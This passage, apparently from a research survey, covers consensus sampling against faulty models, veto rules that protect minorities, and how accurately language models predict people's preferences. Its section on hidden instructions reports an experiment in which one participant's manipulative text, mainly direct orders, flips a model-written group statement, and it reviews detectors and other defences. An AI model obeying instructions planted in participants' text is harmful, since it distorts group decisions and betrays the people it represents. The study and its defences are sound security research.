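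Some evidence comes from the copyright method that inspired consensus sampling. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, train a model on each half, and keep outputs that both models could have produced. They tested a version of this on image generators by adding many copies of two pictures to a standard set of small photographs. Their program rejected an image if a model trained on all the data was more than $2^{500}$ times as likely to produce it as one of the models trained on half the data. This removed 3.5 percent of the images, and none of the 2,000 that remained was a copy of either picture. The test favoured the method, since the models differed sharply on two images and only moderately on the rest, which allowed the two to be filtered out even with such a high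 threshold.

Results for language models were less encouraging. Vyas and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.228 per token between two models with 350 million parameters each, where a divergence of 1 means an overlap of one half. At that rate, the overlap would be about one in seven million after 100 tokens. Two smaller models diverged more, at 0.508 per token, so larger models may overlap more.

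In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on more recent models. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to end every answer with a joke, and also trained one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, despite up to 64 attempts at each. This shows that the method can't remove a small fault from an otherwise acceptable text. It is weak evidence about overlap between harmless models, because nearly every complete answer began with a prefix that the other model would hardly ever write.

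### Ways to get more answers

One remedy is to look for agreement on each token instead of on the whole text. When Narang and colleagues took the minimum of the two models' probabilities at every token, 305 of 320 answers kept the joke and none had a prefix. They also tried a rule that uses the original model, before the extra training, as a reference. The rule changes a token's original probability only if all the trained models moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes. With two trained models, the result is the median of the original probability and the two trained models' probabilities.

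In another test, all four models in a panel learned a useful language task, and some also learned to give bad medical advice. The rule based on the original model kept bad answers to between 2.5 and 5 percent, even when three of the four had learned the bad advice. A looser rule needed the support of only three models. Its bad answers rose from 1 in 80 with one badly trained model to 13 in 80 with two and 36 in 80 with three. Users of such a rule, like users of consensus sampling, have to guess how many models might share a fault.

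Combining models token by token loses the guarantee for whole texts. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found that a token-level product that ignores the text so far can let one model dominate, so that the output reproduces what that model has memorised. Their method gives less weight to whichever model has assigned the higher probability to the text so far, and it reduced copying by a factor of more than 25.

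Kalai and colleagues make several other suggestions:

- Use the method where answers are short or tightly specified, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.
- Have a small, trusted model write every answer, and let the large models supply only short hints. The outputs then all come from similar distributions.
- Multiply the acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 3, the program accepts up to eight times as often, but the risk bound is also eight times as high.

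### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that abstaining is unacceptable for ordinary work such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. Their method, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It begins with the same R attempts. If they all fail, it takes up to s rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each candidate, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

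The price is an extra term in the risk bound:

$$(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

where ρ(U) is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that the term becomes negligible as R grows. But it shrinks slowly when Z is small, which is exactly when ordinary consensus sampling would abstain. The last step can also favour a faulty model. In the three-text example with two attempts, consensus sampling abstains 30 percent of the time and returns the unsafe text 0.2 percent of the time. Reliable Consensus Sampling returns the unsafe text 24 percent of the time, because the faulty model's 0.9 is the largest single probability. More attempts reduce this figure, since the models in the example overlap well.

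In simulations that included colluding models and ensembles with as many unsafe models as safe ones, Cui and colleagues report that the share of requests answered by a safe model rose from 12.6 to 77.4 percent. That measure counts an abstention as a failure. Separating the outcomes gives a different picture:

| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
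| Answer from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| No answer | 75.8% | 0% |

The new method answers far more requests, but it also returns nearly twice as many answers from unsafe models. These unsafe models were made by perturbing the probabilities of real ones, and the measure classifies answers by which model wrote them, not by whether they were harmful.

Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the program flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain. Another addition drops the model that gave the highest probability to an answer that later proves unsafe. This can help with harms that somebody eventually notices, but not with the undetectable harms that motivated consensus sampling.

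### Good answers that only one model finds

Like plurality voting, consensus sampling favors text that several models agree on. If one model gives a brilliant proof a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.001, the program accepts it 0.3 percent of the time, the same rate as for the unsafe text. Kalai and colleagues consider this drawback unavoidable, because a model that alone favors a text could be malicious rather than brilliant. They cite a random number generator that looked like the best design available when the US standards agency approved it but later turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

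Voting can also limit the damage from a faulty model when the votes are on single tokens or short answers. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on every token. An attacker who had altered 10 percent of the data succeeded in 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 35.7 percent against a single model trained on all of it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models that answered only when unanimous. On a set of competition maths problems, the panel answered 85 percent, and 99.5 percent of those answers were right. On a set of harder science questions, only 77 percent of its answers were right, because the models shared errors. Consensus sampling has the same weakness, since a mistake that every model is likely to make easily passes its test.

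## Protecting minorities among unlimited statements, 2026

Overruling a few dissenters makes sense when they are models that may be faulty, but a statement that some people detest is hardly common ground, however many others like it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore object to the Schulze rule, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose group statements. If three members of a group of five rank the same statement first, the rule elects it, whether the other two find it slightly disappointing or intolerable. Many other rules also always elect an option that more than half of the voters rank first. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) points out that a majority can force any option under such rules by ranking it first.

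The Habermas Machine's designers found that minority opinions influenced the wording of the statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this was an average over many discussions, and that a minority needs a guarantee that holds in each discussion.

### What clone-proofness does

The Schulze rule is also clone-proof, meaning that copies of an option don't change the result. Nicolaus Tideman proposed this condition in 1987 to stop similar candidates from splitting the vote (Delemazure, 2026). In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure examined how often such candidates occur in practice, using 2,581 sets of human rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five voters and four statements. In 36.5 percent of the sets, all five voters ranked the same two statements next to each other, compared with 17.3 percent for random rankings.

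But a clone-proof rule also can't take into account how common a type of statement is. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. The voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, so a clone-proof rule has to treat this as a contest between two options. If 51 of 100 voters prefer the insult, it wins. The insult also beats every neutral statement head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so clone-proofness isn't the only cause of this result.

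The protection against copies is also fragile. Delemazure proved that with four or more options, the Schulze rule, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs can all fail if even a tiny fraction of voters rank another option between two near-copies. One of the near-copies may win when both are on the ballot, even though neither would win if the other were removed.

Such failures were fairly uncommon in the Habermas Machine data. For pairs that four of the five voters ranked together, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs met the strict condition about 84 percent of the time, while the Borda count and plurality met it about 72 percent of the time. Delemazure did not test the Schulze rule but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs.

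### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition the power to block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. With unlimited statements, there is no total to take a share of, so Chooi and colleagues use a probability distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model with a fixed prompt. Let μ(S) be the probability that a statement drawn from this distribution belongs to the set S. A coalition T of the n voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

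$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. The number ε is a margin of tolerance. To block a statement when ε = 0, a coalition of 30 percent needs a set of statements with more than 70 percent of the probability.

Suppose seven of ten residents want to close a street to cars, while three shopkeepers depend on deliveries. A model's drafts call for one of three policies:

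| Policy | Share of drafts | Seven residents | Three shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street completely | 25% | First choice | Last choice |
| Close it except for morning deliveries | 45% | Second choice | Second choice |
| Keep it open | 30% | Last choice | First choice |

The Schulze rule elects complete closure. Under the veto core, the shopkeepers can block it because they prefer 75 percent of the drafts to it and need only 70 percent. The other seven can block an open street because they prefer 70 percent of the drafts to it and need more than 30 percent. Neither group can block the compromise, since the shopkeepers prefer only 30 percent of the drafts to it and the other seven prefer only 25 percent.

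The core excludes the insult if at least two of the 100 voters prefer the neutral statements to it. Two voters can block a statement if they both prefer a set of statements with more than 98 percent of the probability, and the neutral statements have 99 percent.

A statement's critical ε is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it, so lower is better. Complete closure has a critical ε of 0.05, the amount by which the shopkeepers exceed what they need to block it. If 49 voters object to the insult, its critical ε is 0.48.

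The Habermas Machine could use the core without any other changes. With 16 drafts and five members, each member could block their three least favourite drafts, and two members could block any draft if they both preferred the same ten others to it. Minorities would have less protection in the final vote on four statements, where one member couldn't block anything and two could block a statement only if both ranked it last.

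### Voting by veto

An acceptable statement exists for every ε above zero. To prove this, Chooi and colleagues adapt Moulin's method of voting by veto. The voters take turns, each removing the remaining statements they like least, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. After all n turns, statements with a total probability of ε are left.

Suppose a coalition T could block one of these survivors, using a set S of statements that all its members prefer to it. The survivor was available at every turn, so no member of T would have vetoed anything in S. The members therefore vetoed only statements outside S, with a total probability of at least |T|/n − ε. But by the definition of blocking, the statements outside S have less probability than that, so no such coalition exists.

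Some tolerance is necessary when the number of statements is infinite. Suppose a model writes statement 1 with probability 1/2, statement 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, and every voter prefers higher-numbered statements. With no tolerance (ε = 0), all the voters together can block any statement in favour of the next one, so the core is empty.

The order of the vetoes can change the winner, although the winner is always in the core. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes veto by consumption, a rule that treats voters equally by having them all strike out their least favourite options at the same time and speed.

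### How many samples are needed

The proof assumes that every voter can examine the whole distribution. Chooi and colleagues' practical algorithm uses samples instead:

1. Draw a number of statements from the distribution.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Remove that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

The number of samples has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε², because a sample of size τ typically misjudges a proportion by about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ and the proportions have to be estimated to within a fraction of ε. For each sampled statement that some coalition can block, the samples are used to estimate the size of that coalition and the probability of the set it prefers. If both estimates are at most ε/4 too low, the coalition can still block the statement within the sample, and the vetoes will remove it. Only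 one coalition per sampled statement matters, so covering all of them adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples, which doesn't depend on the size of the population.

No algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are only two statements and half of the voters prefer each. If the model generates the first slightly more than 50 + 100ε percent of the time, only the first is in the core. If it generates the second that often, only the second is. An algorithm has to tell these cases apart. This is like finding which way a coin is biased, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The same argument applies to the voters when the statements are equally common and the population is almost evenly split.

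Drawing an acceptable statement therefore takes far fewer samples than identifying one. With ε = 0.1, 30 draws include an acceptable statement at least 95 percent of the time. To identify one with the same confidence, the theorem requires about 10,800 statements and almost as many answers from voters, each of whom may have to look through thousands of texts. Voters could compare two statements at a time instead, but the simplest method takes about 58 million comparisons. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments used far fewer samples.

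### Statements that few people support

The veto core excludes statements that are disproportionately bad for some group, but the remaining statements aren't necessarily good. With random rankings, the core contains about half of the options on average. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the statement in the core with the highest Borda score.

A statement can also be in the core even though nearly everyone prefers another particular statement. With 20 equally likely statements, 95 percent of the voters can prefer x to y and still be unable to block y, because x has only 5 percent of the probability. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, measure the resulting loss by placing voters and options in a space of opinions and adding up the voters' distances from the winner. With m options, this total can be up to 2m − 1 times the lowest possible total, or 39 times with 20 options.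 With the best rule for ranked ballots, it is never more than 3 times the lowest. Kizilkaya and Kempe also analyse a range of rules between these extremes, which protect minorities less but have a smaller worst-case loss.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, found the problem in real preferences. They studied which options a society should accept, using a version of the core in which people can't join in blocking an option they approve of. In one dataset of 319 elections, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. In 52 of them, the core included an answer that fewer than half of the voters approved of. In 50 of them, accepting every answer with majority approval instead let through one that a minority was entitled to block.

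Their remedy is to divide a coalition's size by the number of people who approve of the option, instead of by the whole population. If 30 percent object and everyone else approves, the coalition's blocking power rises from 30 to 43 percent. If 5 percent object, it rises only from 5 to 5.3 percent. An option with more opponents than supporters is always blocked.

### Who chooses the distribution

The distribution determines which policies each group can block, so choosing it distributes power among the groups. In the street example, suppose a new prompt raises the share of drafts for complete closure from 25 to 35 percent and lowers the others to 40 and 25 percent. The shopkeepers now prefer only 65 percent of the drafts to complete closure, so they can't block it. The other seven can block the compromise because they prefer 35 percent of the drafts to it, and they need only 30 percent. Complete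 closure becomes the only policy in the core, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Chooi and colleagues say that voters should find the distribution broadly acceptable, and they discuss several candidates. One is the output of a neutral model, perhaps a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. They cite evidence that base models are more politically moderate. Another comes from picking a voter at random and having a model write from that person's point of view, so each group's share of the statements roughly matches its share of the population.

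A third is to make a statement's probability proportional to the total utility it gives the voters, after scaling each voter's utilities to sum to the same total. A coalition then needs to be larger to block a more popular statement, which restores some of the majority's power. If clearly more than half of the voters rank a statement first, and it provides more than half of the total utility, that statement is the only one in the core.

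Writing from each voter's point of view works only if the model can express different views. This can fail, as it did on the *Habermolt* platform, where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without a fresh interview began with the same four words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes about their users.

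Platforms that accept statements from participants have another reason to keep a clone-proof rule. If every submission counted equally in the distribution, a faction could gain blocking power by submitting many versions of its favourite statement. Habermolt lets agents write the candidate statements and still uses the clone-proof Schulze rule. Two AI judges rated its winners the most representative of ten methods, but none of the ten was a veto rule. The measure also counted only how many agents a statement suited better than a baseline, not how badly it suited the rest.

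### Comparing the voting rules

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on six US political topics, the three most and three least polarising from a list of 13. For each topic, they took 100 synthetic personas, invented profiles with details such as age, job, religion and political views. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona and ranked all 100 statements on each persona's behalf. Asking for a complete ranking at once often gave different personas nearly the same list, so the researchers had the model repeatedly pick the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements.

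The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, then computed the winner's critical ε using all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They repeated this about 40 times per topic. The veto rule was veto by consumption, and the last row shows a statement picked at random.

| Rule | Abortion, average | Abortion, 99th percentile | Other five topics, range of averages |
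|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.016 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.143 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.143 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.0203 | 0.233 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.334 | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.310 | 0.0072–0.0108 |

The veto rule was bound to do well on this measure because it picks a winner from the core of its sample. The more useful result is that 20 voters and 20 statements were enough, even though the theorem requires thousands. Plurality did worse than picking at random on every topic, probably because one of 20 statements can win with only a few first-place votes, even if everyone else strongly dislikes it.

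The Schulze rule's average on abortion means that a typical winner exceeded the limit by only about one voter in a hundred. Its worst results were much higher, which supports the argument for a guarantee. But the experiment hardly tests the case of the insult, because the prompt told each persona to write a "bridging" statement that looked for common ground, so few of the statements can have been very offensive. On five of the topics, even a random statement had an average critical ε of about 0.01.

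The same model wrote and ranked these statements, and no human voted on them. Chooi and colleagues also compared the rules on four collections of real ballots, including the human rankings from the Habermas Machine. Among the standard rules, the Borda count again had the lowest critical ε and plurality the highest.

### Statements written by a model

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a consensus statement directly, and had the personas place it in their rankings. They gave the model different amounts of information, then repeated the test with only conservative or only progressive personas. The table shows the average critical ε on abortion. The last row gives the value for a random statement written for another persona.

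| Method | Mixed voters | All conservative | All progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Statements and voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Topic and voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random new statement | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

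With mixed voters, the model's statements on abortion were better than the Schulze rule's winners. They were also better than the Borda count's winners, except when the model wrote from the topic alone. On the other five topics, the Borda count did better than all four ways of writing a statement.

With conservative voters, three of the four methods did worse than a random statement. Chooi and colleagues had expected poor results for any one-sided group, because developers train these models to suit the general population. But the model did nearly as well with progressive voters as with mixed ones, which suggests that what it treats as common ground on abortion leans progressive. Telling the model who the voters were helped most, and kept the average for conservative voters below 0.01 on the other five topics.

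The rankings contain everything the veto rule needs, but they were less useful to the model than they should have been. When the model chose one of the 20 existing statements on abortion for mixed voters, its average was 0.0038 from the texts alone and 0.0143 when it was also given the rankings. A model can draft good statements, but an ordinary program is better at processing the rankings.

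## How well predicted preferences match people, and how they can be manipulated

A language model supplied every ballot in Chooi and colleagues' tests of veto rules. A veto protects a minority only if the predicted ballots show what that minority objects to, and every method that votes on people's behalf likewise depends on accurate predictions. Since 2023, researchers have compared such predictions with what people said.

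### Two tests on opinions about abortion

Fish and colleagues tested their rating predictions on the 100 people whose opinions they had collected for the abortion pilot. GPT-4o received each person's written answers and their ratings of four of the five example statements, with their reasons, and predicted their rating of the fifth. The program averaged the seven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, because averages produce fewer ties than whole numbers. They held out each statement in turn, which gave 500 predictions that were off by 0.93 points on average.

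The model put 87 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for a predictor that always gives the same number. A predictor can beat that baseline using only the popularity of each statement, so Fish and colleagues also compared different people's ratings of the same statement, where popularity doesn't help. The model ordered 83.3 percent of those pairs correctly. These are good results, but the model had an unusual amount of information about each person. Participants wrote as many as 1,324 words, and the model was also given their reactions to four other statements on the same issue.

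Blair and Larson's method treats the probability that a model gives a text as a person's utility for it, so they had to test that assumption. They used an abortion dataset from Fish and colleagues in which 42 people wrote an opinion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an opinion with an instruction to paraphrase it, then computed how probable each statement was as the paraphrase. A statement's score was its average log-probability per token, which is also the basis of their perplexity measure.

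For each person, Blair and Larson compared the scores with the ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. They repeated the test with only the last quarter, half or three quarters of each opinion. The correlation rose as the model received more of each opinion, but they describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text. They suggest that more informative opinions could improve it.

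A predicted ranking can correlate highly with a person's actual ranking and still get their first choice wrong, which is the error that matters most in an election. If the prediction swaps the person's top two statements out of five and gets the rest right, the Spearman correlation is still 0.9.

### Choices between policies in Brazil

Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could let citizens take part in many more decisions, for instance by voting on individual policies on their behalf. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), describes a test of such agents, first reported in a 2024 article with Grandi and Hidalgo. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on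 the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Llama 2 7B was right 76.7 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right about 70 percent of the time.

The baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always choose Bolsonaro's. Each model was compared with this rule in four situations, defined by the volunteer's side and whose proposal the volunteer chose, and the models did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so the bundle rule couldn't make a prediction, the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time. Some of this success may come from fine-tuned models learning from the first half of the volunteers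 which proposals most people prefer.

All six models predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of college-educated volunteers more accurately than those of others. These gaps appeared even though the researchers had balanced the groups in the training data. Some models also changed many of their answers when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

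Predictions for the whole group were more useful. The researchers measured a proposal's popularity by its win rate, the share of comparisons it won. Win rates from a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. With a 25 percent sample, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points.

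### Predicting totals without predicting people

A system can also estimate a population's answers without modelling any of its members. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, create a pool of simulated respondents, each of which is a language model with an invented profile. They then choose weights for these respondents so that the pool reproduces known survey results. Let $d_{jik}$ be 1 if simulated respondent j picks answer k to question i, and 0 otherwise. With weights $w_j$, the estimated share of people who give that answer is

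$$\hat r_{ik}=\sum_j w_j\,d_{jik}$$

The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero and leaves a small ensemble. In tests on held-out questions from 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey, the average squared error was 0.014, which corresponds to an error of roughly 12 percentage points per answer. The method cost about 80 cents per survey.

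The simulated respondents don't correspond to real people, and the paper notes that different pools of them can reproduce the same totals. That is acceptable for a poll but not for a rule that protects minorities. Suppose half of a town supports a new bus route and half supports a toll. The totals are the same whether the same half supports both or each half supports one and opposes the other, but a veto rule would treat these cases very differently.

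### Digital twins of survey respondents

A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would, based on detailed information about them. In a promising early study from 2024, Park and colleagues used interviews to build twins of more than 1,000 people. They reported that the twins matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when surveyed again.

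Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to about 500 earlier questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 studies, many of them new. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy was defined as 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale's width. The predictions scored 0.748, while random answers would score 0.629. When people answered a different set of questions twice, their second answers matched their first with a score of 0.817.

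Twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those given the full record. The full record helped to tell people apart, which accuracy barely measures. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, it raised the correlation between twins and people from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Across all outcomes, the average correlation was about 0.2. A standard statistical model needed answers to a question from about 180 people to match that, so the twins have an advantage on questions nobody has answered yet, including whether people would support a newly written statement.

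The twins' group averages were also inaccurate, differing from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues would expect about the same error from asking only ten people. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's, so the twins understated disagreement.

Here too, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The correlation between twins' answers and people's answers was particularly low on political outcomes, and also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable. Columbia University's DAPLab adds in its summary of the project that richer descriptions of people made the simulated answers more progressive.

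*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reported better results from a small check that compared a model's predicted support for two recommendations with participants' initial votes. When both were sorted into support and opposition, the predictions matched the votes of 81 percent of participants on each recommendation. The correlations between predictions and votes were 0.79 and 0.61. Always predicting support would not produce these correlations, though it could match the 81 percent accuracy if that share of participants were in favour.

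### Average answers and personal differences

A prediction can be accurate without using any information about the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate person p's answer to question i into the average human answer and that person's deviation from it:

$$z_{pi}=\bar z_i+d_{pi}$$

They then test the two parts separately. Their baseline predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. Their second measure is the squared correlation between the real deviations $d_{pi}$ and those the model predicts, which shows how well the model predicts differences between people.

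| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study of digital twins | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey behind the twins | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer beat the models in all four datasets. A model can therefore come close to people's own consistency and still do worse than the average answer. On the survey behind the twins, the model was 89.0 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while the average answer was 92.6 percent as accurate.

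People are not perfectly consistent, so some of each deviation is unpredictable. Ahn and colleagues estimated how much by using questions that the same people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Lasting differences between people made up 61.2 percent of the variation in deviations. Most of this came from reactions to particular questions, not from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The model captured only about a tenth of these specific reactions, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 percent.

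Giving models more information about people, or using newer models, made only a small difference. In the mega-study data, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent of the variation in deviations with no personal information, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained 2.2 to 3.4 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made its predictions nearly as varied as real answers, but worse at identifying who would give which answer. Stronger models have been released since and might do better.

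The model did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on 29 other questions. On the policy questions, it captured 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of variation that came from lasting, question-specific reactions, compared with 0.4 of 49.7 points on the others. This fits the good results from Fish and colleagues, whose model had each person's views on the issue it was predicting. But political outcomes were especially hard to predict in the mega-study, so a political subject alone doesn't make people predictable. A plausible explanation is that predictions work when the available information bears directly on the question.

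Predictions close to the average are a serious problem for voting, because the choice of voting rule matters only to the extent that the predictions capture real differences between people. If a model gave every resident the average resident's ballot, plurality, the Borda count and the Schulze rule would all elect the same statement, and a veto rule would have no dissenting coalition to protect.

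### How one wrong prediction changes a winner

Suppose three people rate two statements from 0 to 6, and a model predicts every rating correctly except Omar's rating of x:

| | x, real | y, real | x, predicted | y, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Petra | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Under the real ratings, x wins by two votes to one and has the higher total, 12 to 11. Under the predicted ratings, y wins by the same vote and leads the total 11 to 10. The winner changes even though the average prediction error is only 0.33 points, about a third of the error in the test by Fish and colleagues.

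In a larger group, errors on the two sides can cancel out. If 1,000 people prefer x to y by 550 to 450 and a tenth of the predictions on each side are wrong, x still wins by 540 to 460. But if the only errors are in a tenth of the predictions for x's supporters, y wins by 505 to 495. A model that predicts the preferences of liberals or graduates more accurately than those of other people can therefore change the result even when few of its predictions are wrong overall.

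### Instructions hidden in opinions

Participants can also manipulate the result through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions or misleading material in their text so that the model departs from its task. Fish and colleagues warned that their process needed protection against this before anyone used it for important decisions. An instruction hidden in one person's opinion affects only their own ballot if the model is predicting that person's rating, but it can affect the whole group if the model is writing a statement from everyone's opinions.

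Gudiño-Rosero, Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo tested this with opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments. They replaced one person's opinion in each group with a manipulative text and had a model write a single group statement. They tried seven small or inexpensive models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. A classifier labelled each statement as supporting the policy, opposing it or ambiguous. The researchers used only cases in which the model's statement had matched the majority before the attack.

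Manipulative texts in favour of a policy turned 79 percent of ambiguous statements and 58 percent of opposing ones into supporting ones. Texts against a policy turned 49 percent of ambiguous statements and 35 percent of supporting ones into opposing ones. Every model was more vulnerable when the original statement was ambiguous, which often means the group was closely divided. A single participant can therefore have the most influence when the group's real preference is unclear.

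The most effective texts gave the model direct orders or insisted that the group could never agree. Emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics worked less well. This suggests that the models' main weakness is difficulty telling participants' opinions apart from the instructions the models are meant to follow, more than susceptibility to persuasion. For nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence from the UK.

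The researchers then added three defences to Llama 3.1 8B, one after another. The table shows how often the group statement took the wrong position during an attack.

| Defences | Wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and removes manipulative texts | 47.7% |
| The program also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Llama also learns to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

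The detector caught more than 99 percent of the manipulative texts and removed no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors therefore can't come from manipulative texts that slipped through. They more likely occur because the model is bad at working out what the majority thinks. This also means the first figure in the table overstates the effect of the attacks. Teaching the model to count helped most, while giving it a calculator instead left an error rate of 29.6 percent.

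Even without an attack, the full defence changed the position of about 15 percent of statements. It also builds majority rule into the writing, which critics of the Habermas Machine object to. The tests covered only texts that a person could read and recognise, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text that evades it.

In the complete Habermas Machine, members rank several statements themselves, so they can reject one that misrepresents them. This further safeguard helps only if the manipulation left some of the other statements unaffected.

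### The power to write the options

A model that writes the options has influence even when nobody attacks it. Open-ended statements are supposed to weaken the organisers' control of the agenda, because participants no longer have to choose from a fixed list. Blair and Larson argue that this control can pass to the model. If the model is told to write a fair statement, its output in effect determines what counts as fair, which compromises to make and which parts of people's opinions to emphasise.

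A voting rule can't undo this influence. In the eight-ballot election described at the start, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If a model offers only a and b, the group chooses a. If it offers only b and c, b wins, and if it offers only a and c, c wins. The model could therefore produce any of the three results even if every ballot is counted honestly. In a real system the bias is more likely to be accidental, as when the GPT model that Chooi and colleagues tested wrote supposed common ground on abortion that suited progressive voters much better than conservative ones.

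Letting participants add their own statements to the final ballot weakens the model's control. Another response is to limit how the result is used. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that preferences depend on the setting in which people decide, and that researchers can seldom capture them objectively. On this view, even an excellent prediction from a questionnaire could miss what a person would conclude after hearing the other participants. Revel and Pénigaud see these systems as useful for exploring opinions and looking for agreement, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact.

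Blair and Larson take the same view of their own method. They suggest giving the statement back to the group as another contribution to the discussion, which might reveal a point of agreement that nobody had noticed. A wrong prediction then does much less harm, because people can reject the text. But they still have to read, discuss and vote, which is the work that virtual democracy was meant to save them.
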